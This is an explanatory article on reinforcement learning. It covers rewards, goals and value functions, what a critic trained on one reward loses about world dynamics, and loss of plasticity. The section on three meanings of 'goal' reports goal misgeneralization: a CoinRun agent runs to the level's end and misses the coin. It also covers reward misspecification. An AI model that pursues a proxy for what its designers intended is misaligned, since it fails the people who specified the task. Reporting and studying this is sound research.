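# Can reward functions be separated from goals? Goal-agnostic reinforcement learning and what a value function fitted to one reward loses

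## What are rewards, goals and value functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is called the environment. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. Over many rounds, the agent comes to favor the actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers have trained walking robots and game-playing programs this way, and developers now use the same methods on large language models.

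Anyone who wants such an agent to do something has to express it through the reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives some typical rewards. A robot learning to walk earns reward in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze loses a point for every step before it gets out. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

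### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions the agent can take. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function gives a number for each step. That number can depend on the state, the action and the next state, but a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state is enough here. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

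"Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. If a robot's battery level affects whether it can cross the room, the battery level has to be part of the state.

The reward function is the only one of these components that reflects what somebody wants. Changing it doesn't change the transition function, so a door opens the same way whether or not the robot is rewarded for going through it.

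Whether the reward comes from the agent or its environment is partly a matter of convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the reward computation outside the agent, even when the robot's own hardware performs it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, first describes an agent that has an internal goal and computes its own rewards by comparing its state with that goal. A few pages later, the survey's definition of a Markov decision process puts the reward back in the environment. The mathematics is the same either way, but the two pictures show how easily "reward" and "goal" are conflated.

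### Value functions and the Bellman equation

An agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly at most tasks, because an action that pays now may lead somewhere poor. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite when the agent goes on forever, and it favours quick routes over slow ones. In one of Murphy's examples, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read the discount as meaning that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

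The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, given that the agent follows some particular policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, even if the policy would choose a different action, and follows the policy after that. An agent that has Q for the best policy can act well by choosing the action with the highest Q value in each state.

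Both functions obey a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and the derivation is short. Every term of the return after the first contains a factor of γ, so take it out:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + …) = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Now average both sides over everything that might happen from state s. The present reward is just r(s), which leaves

V(s) = r(s) + γ E[Gₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s]

Once the next state s′ has arrived, the Markov condition makes the earlier history irrelevant, so the expected return from there on is V(s′). To get the average, weight each V(s′) by the probability of landing there:

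V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This is the Bellman equation. The value of a state is its reward plus the discount times the expected value of the next state. For Q, the first action is given, so there is no average over actions: Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′). For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average. The infinite sum is now a set of equations, one per state. For a given policy and a discount below 1, they have exactly one solution.

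### A world with five states

A world of five states, A to E, is small enough to solve by hand. From A, the action "right" leads to B and "down" leads to D. B always leads to C. Once the agent is in C, D or E, it stays there, but it can't reach E from any other state. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in C and nothing anywhere else. The discount factor is 0.5.

C leads only to itself, so the Bellman equation gives V(C) = 1 + 0.5 × V(C). Its solution is V(C) = 2, which is also the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. B gives no reward but leads to C, so V(B) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. For D, the equation is V(D) = 0.5 × V(D), so V(D) = 0, and V(E) = 0 for the same reason. The only real decision is at A, where Q(A, right) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and Q(A, down) = 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. The best policy is to go right, so V(A) = 0.5.

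| State | Leads to | Reward per step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B ("right") or D ("down") | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | C | 0 | 1 |
| C | C | 1 | 2 |
| D | D | 0 | 0 |
| E | E (no way in) | 0 | 0 |

The last column depends on the policy and the discount as well as the reward. An agent that always went down from A would have V(A) = 0, and one that tossed a coin there would have V(A) = 0.25. With a discount of 0.9 and a policy of always going right, the values of A, B and C would be 8.1, 9 and 10.

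### Learning the values from experience

Solving the equations by hand requires knowing the transition and reward functions, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment knows neither. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the three classical methods. Dynamic programming works directly from the Bellman equation when the dynamics are known. Monte Carlo learning averages the complete returns from the agent's runs. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, corrects the value estimate after every step.

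In temporal-difference learning the agent keeps a table of guesses. Each time it moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it compares the old guess V(s) with r + γV(s′). If the guesses were right, the two would be equal on average. The agent shifts the old guess some of the way towards the new figure:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate. In the five-state world, an agent that goes right starts with every guess at 0 and η = 1. On the first pass, the guesses for A and B stay at 0 because the guess for the next state is still 0. While the agent is in C, the guess for C rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. If the experimenter then puts the agent back at A, the second pass raises the guess for B to 0.875, and the third raises the guess for A above 0 for the first time, to 0.4375.

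The agent corrects each guess towards a figure that is itself partly a guess, which is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo learning avoids this by waiting for the whole return, but whole returns are noisy, and in C the agent would wait for ever. With a table, temporal-difference learning converges on the correct values under suitable conditions, one of which is that the agent keeps visiting every state. The guess for E will never change from its starting number, and neither will the guess for D if the agent never tries "down". A table is not feasible in large problems, so a neural network, called the critic, approximates V or Q instead. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, and the estimates can diverge.

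At no point in this procedure does the agent record that "right" leads from A to B. Learning of this kind is model-free: the agent finds out how good states and actions are without finding out what leads to what. A model-based agent learns a world model, an approximation of the transition function, and then plans with it by working out where possible actions would lead. In the five-state world its memory would hold the second column of the table, where the model-free agent's holds the fourth. (The successor representation, which records how much time the agent will spend in each state, lies somewhere between.)

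Murphy describes the tradeoff between model-free methods and agents that plan as they act. Model-free methods can need enormous amounts of experience; OpenAI's robot hand took 100 years of simulated practice to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A planning agent can train its world model on data that contain no rewards and then optimise any reward function it is given. But it makes decisions more slowly, and its plans become unreliable when they lead into states the data didn't cover.

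### Three meanings of "goal"

It is natural to say that the agent's goal in the five-state world is to reach C, although none of the equations above contains a goal. The literature uses "goal" in three senses, which this description doesn't distinguish.

A goal can be a target state that somebody gives the agent as data, like the address a driver types into a navigation system. The reward is then 1 when the agent is in the target state and 0 otherwise. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) built value functions V(s, g) that take the target g as an input.

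A goal can also be what the designer wants. Suppose C is a charging dock and the designer wants the robot to have a full battery. Reward for standing in C is only a proxy for that goal, because the robot would still collect it if the dock were dead. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping. The reward adds up to 1 however long the robot takes to escape, so it doesn't favour the quick escape the designer wanted. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say a common source of such errors is that reward functions often mix the ends people care about with their beliefs about how to achieve them.

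Finally, a goal can be what a trained agent actually pursues. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent ran competently to the end of the level but missed the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) had the same outcome, but an agent trained on more varied levels, with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level, went on to collect coins anywhere.

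The reward in these experiments was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that sought the coin and an agent that sought the end of the level would receive the same reward. The five-state world has the same ambiguity. An agent that goes right from A may be heading for C or for B, or may have learned only to go right.

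Whether reward functions can be separated from goals is therefore three questions, and an answer to one does not carry over to the others.

The first question is whether an agent can store its knowledge of the world separately from the reward it was learning under, so that the knowledge is still useful when someone sets a different target. This is an engineering question that experiments can answer. A world model is one way to do it, but how many resources that takes, and whether another method would need fewer, are still open questions.

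A separate question is whether a designer can write down what they want as a reward function at all. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto answer with the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy is more guarded, and holds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Solving the storage problem would not settle this question, because an agent that could serve any reward function would still need somebody to supply the right one.

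As CoinRun shows, a trained agent need not pursue the reward that trained it. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner goes further and argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. On this view, reward shapes the network during training, but what the network ends up seeking is a separate matter. A contributor to the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the thesis fails even for model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, because such training can produce a network that runs a learning algorithm of its own. The Bellman equation cannot settle this disagreement, because every policy has a value function for every reward, including rewards that had no part in producing the policy.

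## What does a value function for one reward throw away?

A twin of the five-state world differs from the original only in that "down" leads from A to E instead of from A to D. Both worlds give a reward of 1 for each step in C and use a discount of 0.5.

An agent trained in the twin learns the same value table. D and E are both dead ends that give no reward, so Q(A, down) is 0 whichever of them the action leads to. Q(A, right) is 0.5 in both worlds, so you can't tell from the table alone which world the agent learned in.

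This does no harm while the reward stays in C, because going right is the best policy in both worlds. But suppose the designer moves the reward to D, so the agent gets 1 for each step in D and nothing in C. Now V(D) = 2. In the original world, Q(A, down) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and Q(A, right) = 0, so the agent should go down. In the twin, Q(A, down) is still 0, and the agent cannot reach the reward. The old table has "right" at 0.5 and "down" at 0, so an agent that kept using it would go right and collect nothing.

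More experience would fix this, but just telling the agent where the new reward is would not. The old table fits both worlds, even though the correct value of "down" is 1 in one and 0 in the other.

The agent did once have the missing fact. At some point in training it went down from A and found itself in D. The learning rule used that event to adjust one number and then had no further use for it. Many agents do keep a log of past transitions, called a replay buffer, to train on again. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, calls this log the simplest dynamics model that most value-based algorithms have, and an agent that still had it could look up where "down" leads. Without the log, everything depends on what the values themselves preserve. (Assume for now that the values are exact. Whether training on one reward also damages the network that stores them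 is a separate matter.)

### What the values still reveal

The table does contain some information about the transitions. Rearranging the Bellman equation for Q gives

(Q(s, a) − r(s)) / γ = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The values, the reward function and the discount determine the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is the average value of the next state. Each state and action therefore gives one linear equation that constrains where the action leads.

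For "right" at A, the left-hand side is (0.5 − 0) / 0.5 = 1. If every action has one certain outcome, "right" must lead to B, the only state with a value of 1. For "down", the left-hand side is 0, so it could lead to either D or E, which both have a value of 0. Because of the same tie, the table also allows D to lead to E and E to lead to D. In all, eight deterministic worlds fit the table.

Adamczyk's method for extracting a model from a finished value function is based on this equation. It works in a deterministic world with finitely many states if every state has a different value and the error in each estimate is less than δ / (2/γ + 2), where δ is the smallest gap between two values and γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.5, this limit is a sixth of the gap.

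A designer could create such a gap on purpose. Suppose the agent gets 0.01 for each step in D, on top of the reward in C. Then V(D) = 0.02, and the equation for "down" gives 0.02 in the original world and 0 in the twin. The best policy is still to go right, but the table now distinguishes the two worlds, as long as its values are accurate to within about 0.003.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, the Q-values for a single reward function are enough to recover every transition, for almost every reward function. "Almost every" is meant in the mathematical sense, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. People don't draw rewards at random, though, and a very common choice is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In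 a maze, this reward gives the same value to all states that are equally far from the goal. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the reward, which breaks the ties for the same reason that the 0.01 in D does.

If actions can have random outcomes, the value function reveals much less about where they lead. The equation for "right" requires only that the next state be worth 1 on average. That holds if "right" always leads to B, but also if it leads to C, worth 2, or D, worth 0, with equal probability. The exceptions are actions whose next state must have the highest or lowest value. For example, the action in B must lead to a state worth 2 on average. Only C is worth 2 and no state is worth more, so the action must always lead to C.

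### Adding more rewards

Suppose the agent learns a separate value table for each of three rewards, one each in C, D and E. In the original world, the tables look like this.

| Reward in | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) | V(E) | Q(A, right) | Q(A, down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The unknown probabilities that an action taken in A leads to each state are p(A) to p(E). For "down", the D row is enough to find them. Its equation is p(A) + 2p(D) = (1 − 0) / 0.5 = 2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p(D) must be 1.

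Working out where "right" leads takes more steps. The C row gives 0.5p(A) + p(B) + 2p(C) = 1. The D row gives p(A) + 2p(D) = 0, so p(A) and p(D) are both 0, because probabilities can't be negative. This rules out a coin flip between C and D, but not one between C and E. The E row rules that out too, because it gives 2p(E) = 0. The C row is now p(B) + 2p(C) = 1, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so p(B) + p(C) = 1. Therefore p(C) = 0, and "right" always leads to B.

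Three rewards were enough here only because probabilities can't be negative. Without that constraint, five states give five unknown probabilities for each action. The rule that they add up to 1 provides one equation, and each reward provides one more, so four rewards are enough if the equations are independent. This means the four lists of state values and the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which represents the rule that probabilities add up to 1, must all be linearly independent.

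Four different rewards don't guarantee this. A reward in B gives the values 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0. Adding these to the three rows above gives every state a total of 2, so the equation from B adds nothing to the other three and the adding-up rule. A reward in A would have added an independent equation, and so would the reward in B at any discount other than 0.5. Letcher and colleagues prove that if the set of rewards includes one for each state, then for any given policy the equations fail to be independent at only finitely many discounts. They also show that fewer rewards are needed when actions have few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N states, then in the generic case N − 1 rewards are enough when one knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 when one doesn't.

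More tables for the same reward could not separate the original world from its twin, because a reward in C makes "down" worthless in both worlds for every policy and every discount. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that, with four or more states, there are worlds whose transitions nobody could recover from one reward, even given its values for all policies and all discounts.

An agent can get enough rewards by making them up. In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) observe that a value function for one reward can't be sufficient for an agent that has to solve many tasks. Their agent treats every state in which it can end an episode as a possible goal. While it practises reaching one goal, it gives itself a large penalty for ending anywhere else. It learns a table Q(s, g, a), with a separate value for each goal g. If every state is a goal, there are as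 many Bellman equations for each action as there are states, and solving them gives the transition probabilities.

They tried this in Four Rooms, a small grid of rooms joined by gaps in the walls. Each move gave a reward of -0.1, and stopping in the right place gave 10. They used the learned values to infer where each move from the centre of a room would lead. Some of these inferences were wrong because the agent hadn't learned accurate values for every combination of position and goal. The inference worked when they used only neighbouring positions, but this required building in the fact that a move can't take the agent further than a neighbouring position. They then let the agent plan with the inferred transitions as it learned, but only where the Bellman equations held to within a very small error, because inferences made early in training would have hurt learning more than they helped.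 With this restriction, the agent needed less experience than it did without planning. The proofs cover only deterministic worlds.

The values are also useful without extracting the transitions. If a new task differs only in the reward for finishing in each state, the agent can work out the best policy from its existing table once it knows those rewards. In a companion paper with the same main title, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022) also combined tables for different tasks. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares in a simple video game, the agent could collect objects that were blue and square, or one but not the other, with no further training.

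Letcher and colleagues extract a model of the world from an agent's values, using a procedure called P-learning. Ordinary value learning adjusts the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation in a fixed world, whereas P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts the model until the equation holds. Recovering the model almost perfectly took 1 goal in a deterministic version of Four Rooms, 4 in a version with wind and 20 in a version with random teleporting.

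The next test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The agent had only four goals, each a point for the fingertip to touch, although the theory requires infinitely many. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model did almost as well as possible on new tasks, including one that required the joints to reach a certain speed, even though every training reward had depended on position alone. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, an agent trained on positions and another trained on speeds yielded almost the same model.

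These experiments are consistent with the twin worlds, because motion in Reacher is smooth and deterministic, and four different rewards leave far fewer ties than one reward in a single state of a five-state table. But the experiments show that the worst case is a bad guide to what a particular critic has lost. The agent doesn't benefit until somebody extracts the model, because it acts on Q-values for the old goals. P-learning also needs the Q-values and the reward functions, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it on very large finite worlds or extended it to agents that see only part of the state.

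### Which worlds count as the same

The relation between the original world and its twin has a name, value equivalence, and an exact definition, from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model, in their sense, is a reward function together with a transition function. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The model's Bellman update of v is

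(T v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with v in place of the true values. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy in the one set and every function in the other.

If the only function is the value table for a reward in C, the original world and the twin are value equivalent for every policy, because that table has 0 for both D and E. They are no longer equivalent once we add the table for a reward in D. For the policy of always going down, the update at A is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the original world and 0.5 × 0 = 0 in the twin.

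Adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and the set always contains the true model. Adding a weighted sum of functions already included leaves the set unchanged. For a known reward function, Grimm and colleagues give an upper limit of |S|(|S||A| − mk) on the number of dimensions of this set, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, m the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions.

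If both actions were available in all five states, describing the transitions would take 40 free numbers, four for each of the ten pairs of state and action. With two policies, "always right" and "always down", the limit is 40 for one function and falls by 10 with each further function, reaching 0 at five. One of the five can be a constant function, which excludes nothing because transition probabilities always add up to 1. Only the other four narrow down the transitions, and these are the four independent rewards from the earlier count.

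Grimm and colleagues accept this leftover freedom because they want models that get the relevant updates right and ignore the rest, so that a small model needn't use capacity on details that don't matter. The later *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) goes further and requires only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the real world. Many models can meet this looser condition even when the set includes every policy. If the state includes something that never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, the model can have it change in any way.

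They prove that a policy that is optimal in any of the remaining models is also optimal in the real world, so each model is still good enough for planning. The twin is an example. With the reward in C, every policy has the same values in both worlds, so an agent that planned in the twin would correctly choose "right". The guarantee is for that reward only. With the reward in D, the twin is useless as a model of the original world, because where "down" leads now matters.

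The guarantee also depends on covering enough policies. Covering every deterministic policy is enough, but no agent in a large environment tries them all. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system that learns a model of this kind. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Its model predicts future rewards, values and the program's own choices of action, but not what the board or screen will look like next. MuZero searches through these predictions before each move. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training objective pushes the model towards proper value equivalence.

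In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They also trained 30 agents for 1 million steps on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the rewards from a sequence of actions, and compared the predictions with the real environment's rewards.

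Predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect over a few steps. The errors grew as the sequences approached the maximum length used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

The models did worse on unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues tested them on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, except in Breakout, where five steps may be too short for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. This is a serious weakness in a planner, because planning is meant to find something better than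 the current policy.

He et al. tested how much MuZero's model could contribute on its own. They removed the learned policy that normally guides the search towards promising moves, and estimated the value of distant positions by playing random moves inside the model. In Cart Pole the search still worked to some extent, though far less well than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. With the learned policy restored, planning helped somewhat in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but in Breakout it never beat the learned policy alone. They found evidence that the policy keeps the search among actions the agent would probably have taken anyway, where the model is more accurate.

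None of these tests changed the reward. The twin worlds differ only in facts that are irrelevant to the current task, but the MuZero models were wrong about facts that mattered for the task they had trained on. The theory of value equivalence describes what a perfect learner could safely ignore, and a real learner loses more. It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from predicting values and how much from having seen only the agent's own behaviour, because He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model to predict the next screen.

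### What an agent's choices reveal

So far, the observer has had access to the agent's values. Often the observer can see only the agent's actions, which reveal less. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks what someone could infer about the transitions from knowing only the best actions for every possible reward of a certain form.

If rewards depend on the state and the action, knowing the best actions for every possible reward still doesn't fully determine the transition probabilities. In a world with five states, two actions in each, and a nonzero probability for every transition, 40 numbers describe the transitions, and a 20-dimensional family of alternatives has the same best actions for every reward. With more actions per state, a smaller share of these numbers is left undetermined. Rewards that depend only on the state, as in the earlier five-state example, reveal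 less. Rewards that can also depend on the next state usually reveal the transitions exactly, at least wherever the agent has a choice of actions, because an experimenter can offer a reward for landing in a particular state after one action and see whether the agent chooses that action.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea to prove a converse to the twin-world example. If an agent does well at a wide enough range of goals, one can calculate the transitions from its policy.

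Their goals require the agent to reach a target state, or take a particular action in one, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained, so that the agent must achieve them in order, and chains can be joined by "or", so that completing any one of them is enough. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest chain. A bounded goal-conditioned agent has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or was trained. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other.

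For such an agent, an algorithm that sees only the policy can estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The algorithm uses either-or goals. To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, it has the agent go to s, take the action, return and repeat, for a total of, say, ten attempts. The agent can pursue either of two outcomes: s′ comes up at most r times, or it comes up more than r times. A good agent pursues the likelier outcome, and its actions show which one it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.7, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has a 35% chance, so the agent pursues "more than 6". At r = 7 it switches, because "at most 7" has a 62% chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 indicates a probability of about 0.7. More attempts locate the switch more precisely, which is why the error shrinks with depth.

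If p = 0.5, the maximum depth is 51 and the agent always matches the best possible success rate (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would need a depth of 501 for the same guarantee. So even a rather unreliable agent must encode the transitions accurately if it can handle very long chains. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. For p = 0.01, with depth 51 and δ = 0, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

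Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered transitions were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This suggests that occasional total failures don't matter much, though the test world was small.

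This result is compatible with Batra's, where even the best actions for every state-and-action reward didn't determine the transitions, because the two results use different kinds of goals. A goal like "at most 7 times out of 10" depends on what has already happened, and a reward based only on the current state and action can't express that unless the state includes a running count.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents with no foresight. If an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, but has no competence at longer goals, its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal. It would choose "right" over "down" whether their chances of success were 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%.

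In the title *General agents contain world models*, "contain" means only that somebody could calculate the transitions from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues are clear that this doesn't show the agent uses them to plan. They also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", but the theorem doesn't rule out producing one by model-free training. It implies that any training method that did so would have put the transitions into the policy, and model-free training did something close to this with the Reacher agent's Q-values. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to less general agents, to agents that choose at random among actions, and to some settings where agents can't see the whole state. But if all states look alike to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the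 transitions, and then nobody can recover them from it.

For an agent with a single simple goal, the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent that pursues only C goes right from A in both the original world and the twin, so an observer can't tell from its policy where "down" leads. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to either world, because nothing leads out of C, D or E. But suppose that at every step in C, D or E there were a small chance of the agent being moved to one of the five states at random. Every state would then be reachable from every other in both worlds, and an agent rewarded only for being in C would still go right from A in both. To find out from its behaviour whether it knew the way to D, an observer would have to give it a reason to go there.

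## Does a critic trained on one reward help or hinder learning the next?

An agent whose value table never recorded where "down" leads can still find out by moving down, and it can overwrite an old value as easily as it wrote the first one. But a neural network uses the same weights to compute the value of every state, so training it on one reward changes how it responds to all later training and can make it worse at learning anything new.

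Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old abilities. They list as a separate requirement that an agent should pick up reusable knowledge before any reward makes it useful. The agent in the twin worlds failed to meet that requirement, although its ability to learn was intact.

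Old values can also hinder an agent whose ability to learn is undamaged. When the designer moves the reward in the five-state world from C to D, an agent that starts from its old table and always takes the highest-valued action still goes right. It now gets no reward in C, and with a learning rate of 1 the value of C halves at every step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The value never reaches 0, so the agent always rates "right" above "down" and never finds D. An agent with a blank table would choose at random at A and find D half the time on its first try. Occasional random actions would let the first agent find D, but until then its old table is worse than a blank one. *Optimistic Transfer under Task Shift via Bellman Alignment* (Chai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a general form of this problem. It finds that naively reusing value updates from an old task introduces a systematic bias, and it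 proposes a correction.

### Capacity loss

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied damage to the network itself. They started from the observation that a critic's training targets change whenever the agent finds a new source of reward or improves its policy, even if the reward function stays the same. The critic therefore has to solve a long series of prediction problems.

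Their first measure of capacity is the error that remains after the network, starting from its current weights, is trained for a fixed number of steps to imitate a new, arbitrary function. They began without reinforcement learning, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits and the outputs of a randomly initialised network as targets. After each round of training they drew a new random network and continued from the current weights, for 30 rounds. Small networks got steadily worse at fitting the new targets, while the largest, with about a million parameters for the 1,000 images, got better.

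They then took saved copies of three standard agents at different stages of learning Atari games and trained each copy to imitate random networks. In most games, the later copies were modestly worse at this imitation.

The second measure, feature rank, is computed from the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The final layer computes a value as a weighted sum of these features. Lyle and colleagues put the features of many states into a matrix, one row per state, and count the singular values above a small threshold. This count is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If it is low, retraining the final layer alone can't give different values to many of the states.

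Sparse rewards push the rank down. Until the agent finds a reward, the correct value of every state is zero. A network can output zero because its final weights are zero, which is harmless, or because its features are zero, which leaves the final layer nothing to work with. Lyle and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which very many output layers, or heads, share one set of features. Each head has its own random weights, which stay fixed. The only way for all the heads to output zero is for the features to vanish, and with no reward the features follow

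dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

Here Φ is the matrix of features, P holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The solution shrinks to zero in every state. For example, state C leads only to itself, so each of its features shrinks as e^(−0.5t) when the discount is 0.5.

The same analysis also covers critics that do find a reward. Lyle and colleagues consider two ways of scaling the heads as their number grows. In one, the features go to zero whatever the reward is. In the other, each feature converges to a random multiple of the value function for that one reward, (I − γP)⁻¹R, where R is the list of rewards. In the five-state world with the reward in C, every feature would be a multiple of the list 0.5, 1, 2, 0, 0. Retraining the final layer could only rescale this list, so the value of D would stay at 0 until the earlier layers changed.

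Real critics have few heads, their final weights change during training, and they learn in discrete steps, so this indicates only the direction of the pressure. In practice, features that stay near zero can also get stuck there. Most of these networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit passes back no training signal while its output is zero.

The Atari results fit this picture fairly well. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must do many things right before scoring, feature rank fell, most sharply in an agent with many output heads. It stayed higher in Pong, where points come often. In the hard games where an agent called Rainbow fell short of human level, its runs with low feature rank scored less than half the human average. One agent, on a version of Pong with fewer rewards, learned to play only after its features had recovered from a collapse.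 But high rank didn't guarantee success. The two measures also differed in games with frequent rewards, where the ability to fit random targets declined but feature rank showed no consistent fall.

### What InFeR does

The remedy that Lyle and colleagues propose, Initial Feature Regularization or InFeR, adds a term to the training loss. They attach ten extra outputs to the features and record what these outputs would have been at the start of training. The extra term is

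Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

where gᵢ is one of the extra outputs, x a state, θ the current weights and θ₀ the initial ones. The factor β, set to 100, magnifies the initial outputs. The extra outputs play no part in choosing actions. But they differ from state to state, so the network can't reproduce them if its features have collapsed.

Adding InFeR to Rainbow improved results overall across 57 Atari games, mostly in games where Rainbow had done much worse than people. The most striking result was in Montezuma's Revenge, where double DQN, a simpler agent that explores only by taking occasional random actions, had never scored a point. With InFeR, it overtook standard Rainbow, which has a better exploration method, in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. So poor exploration was only part of the problem, because the agent had also been failing to learn from what it found.

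InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown, which suggests that the extra outputs had been using capacity the smaller network needed. Giving the final layer fixed random features didn't help, so the benefit must come from InFeR's effect on the earlier layers.

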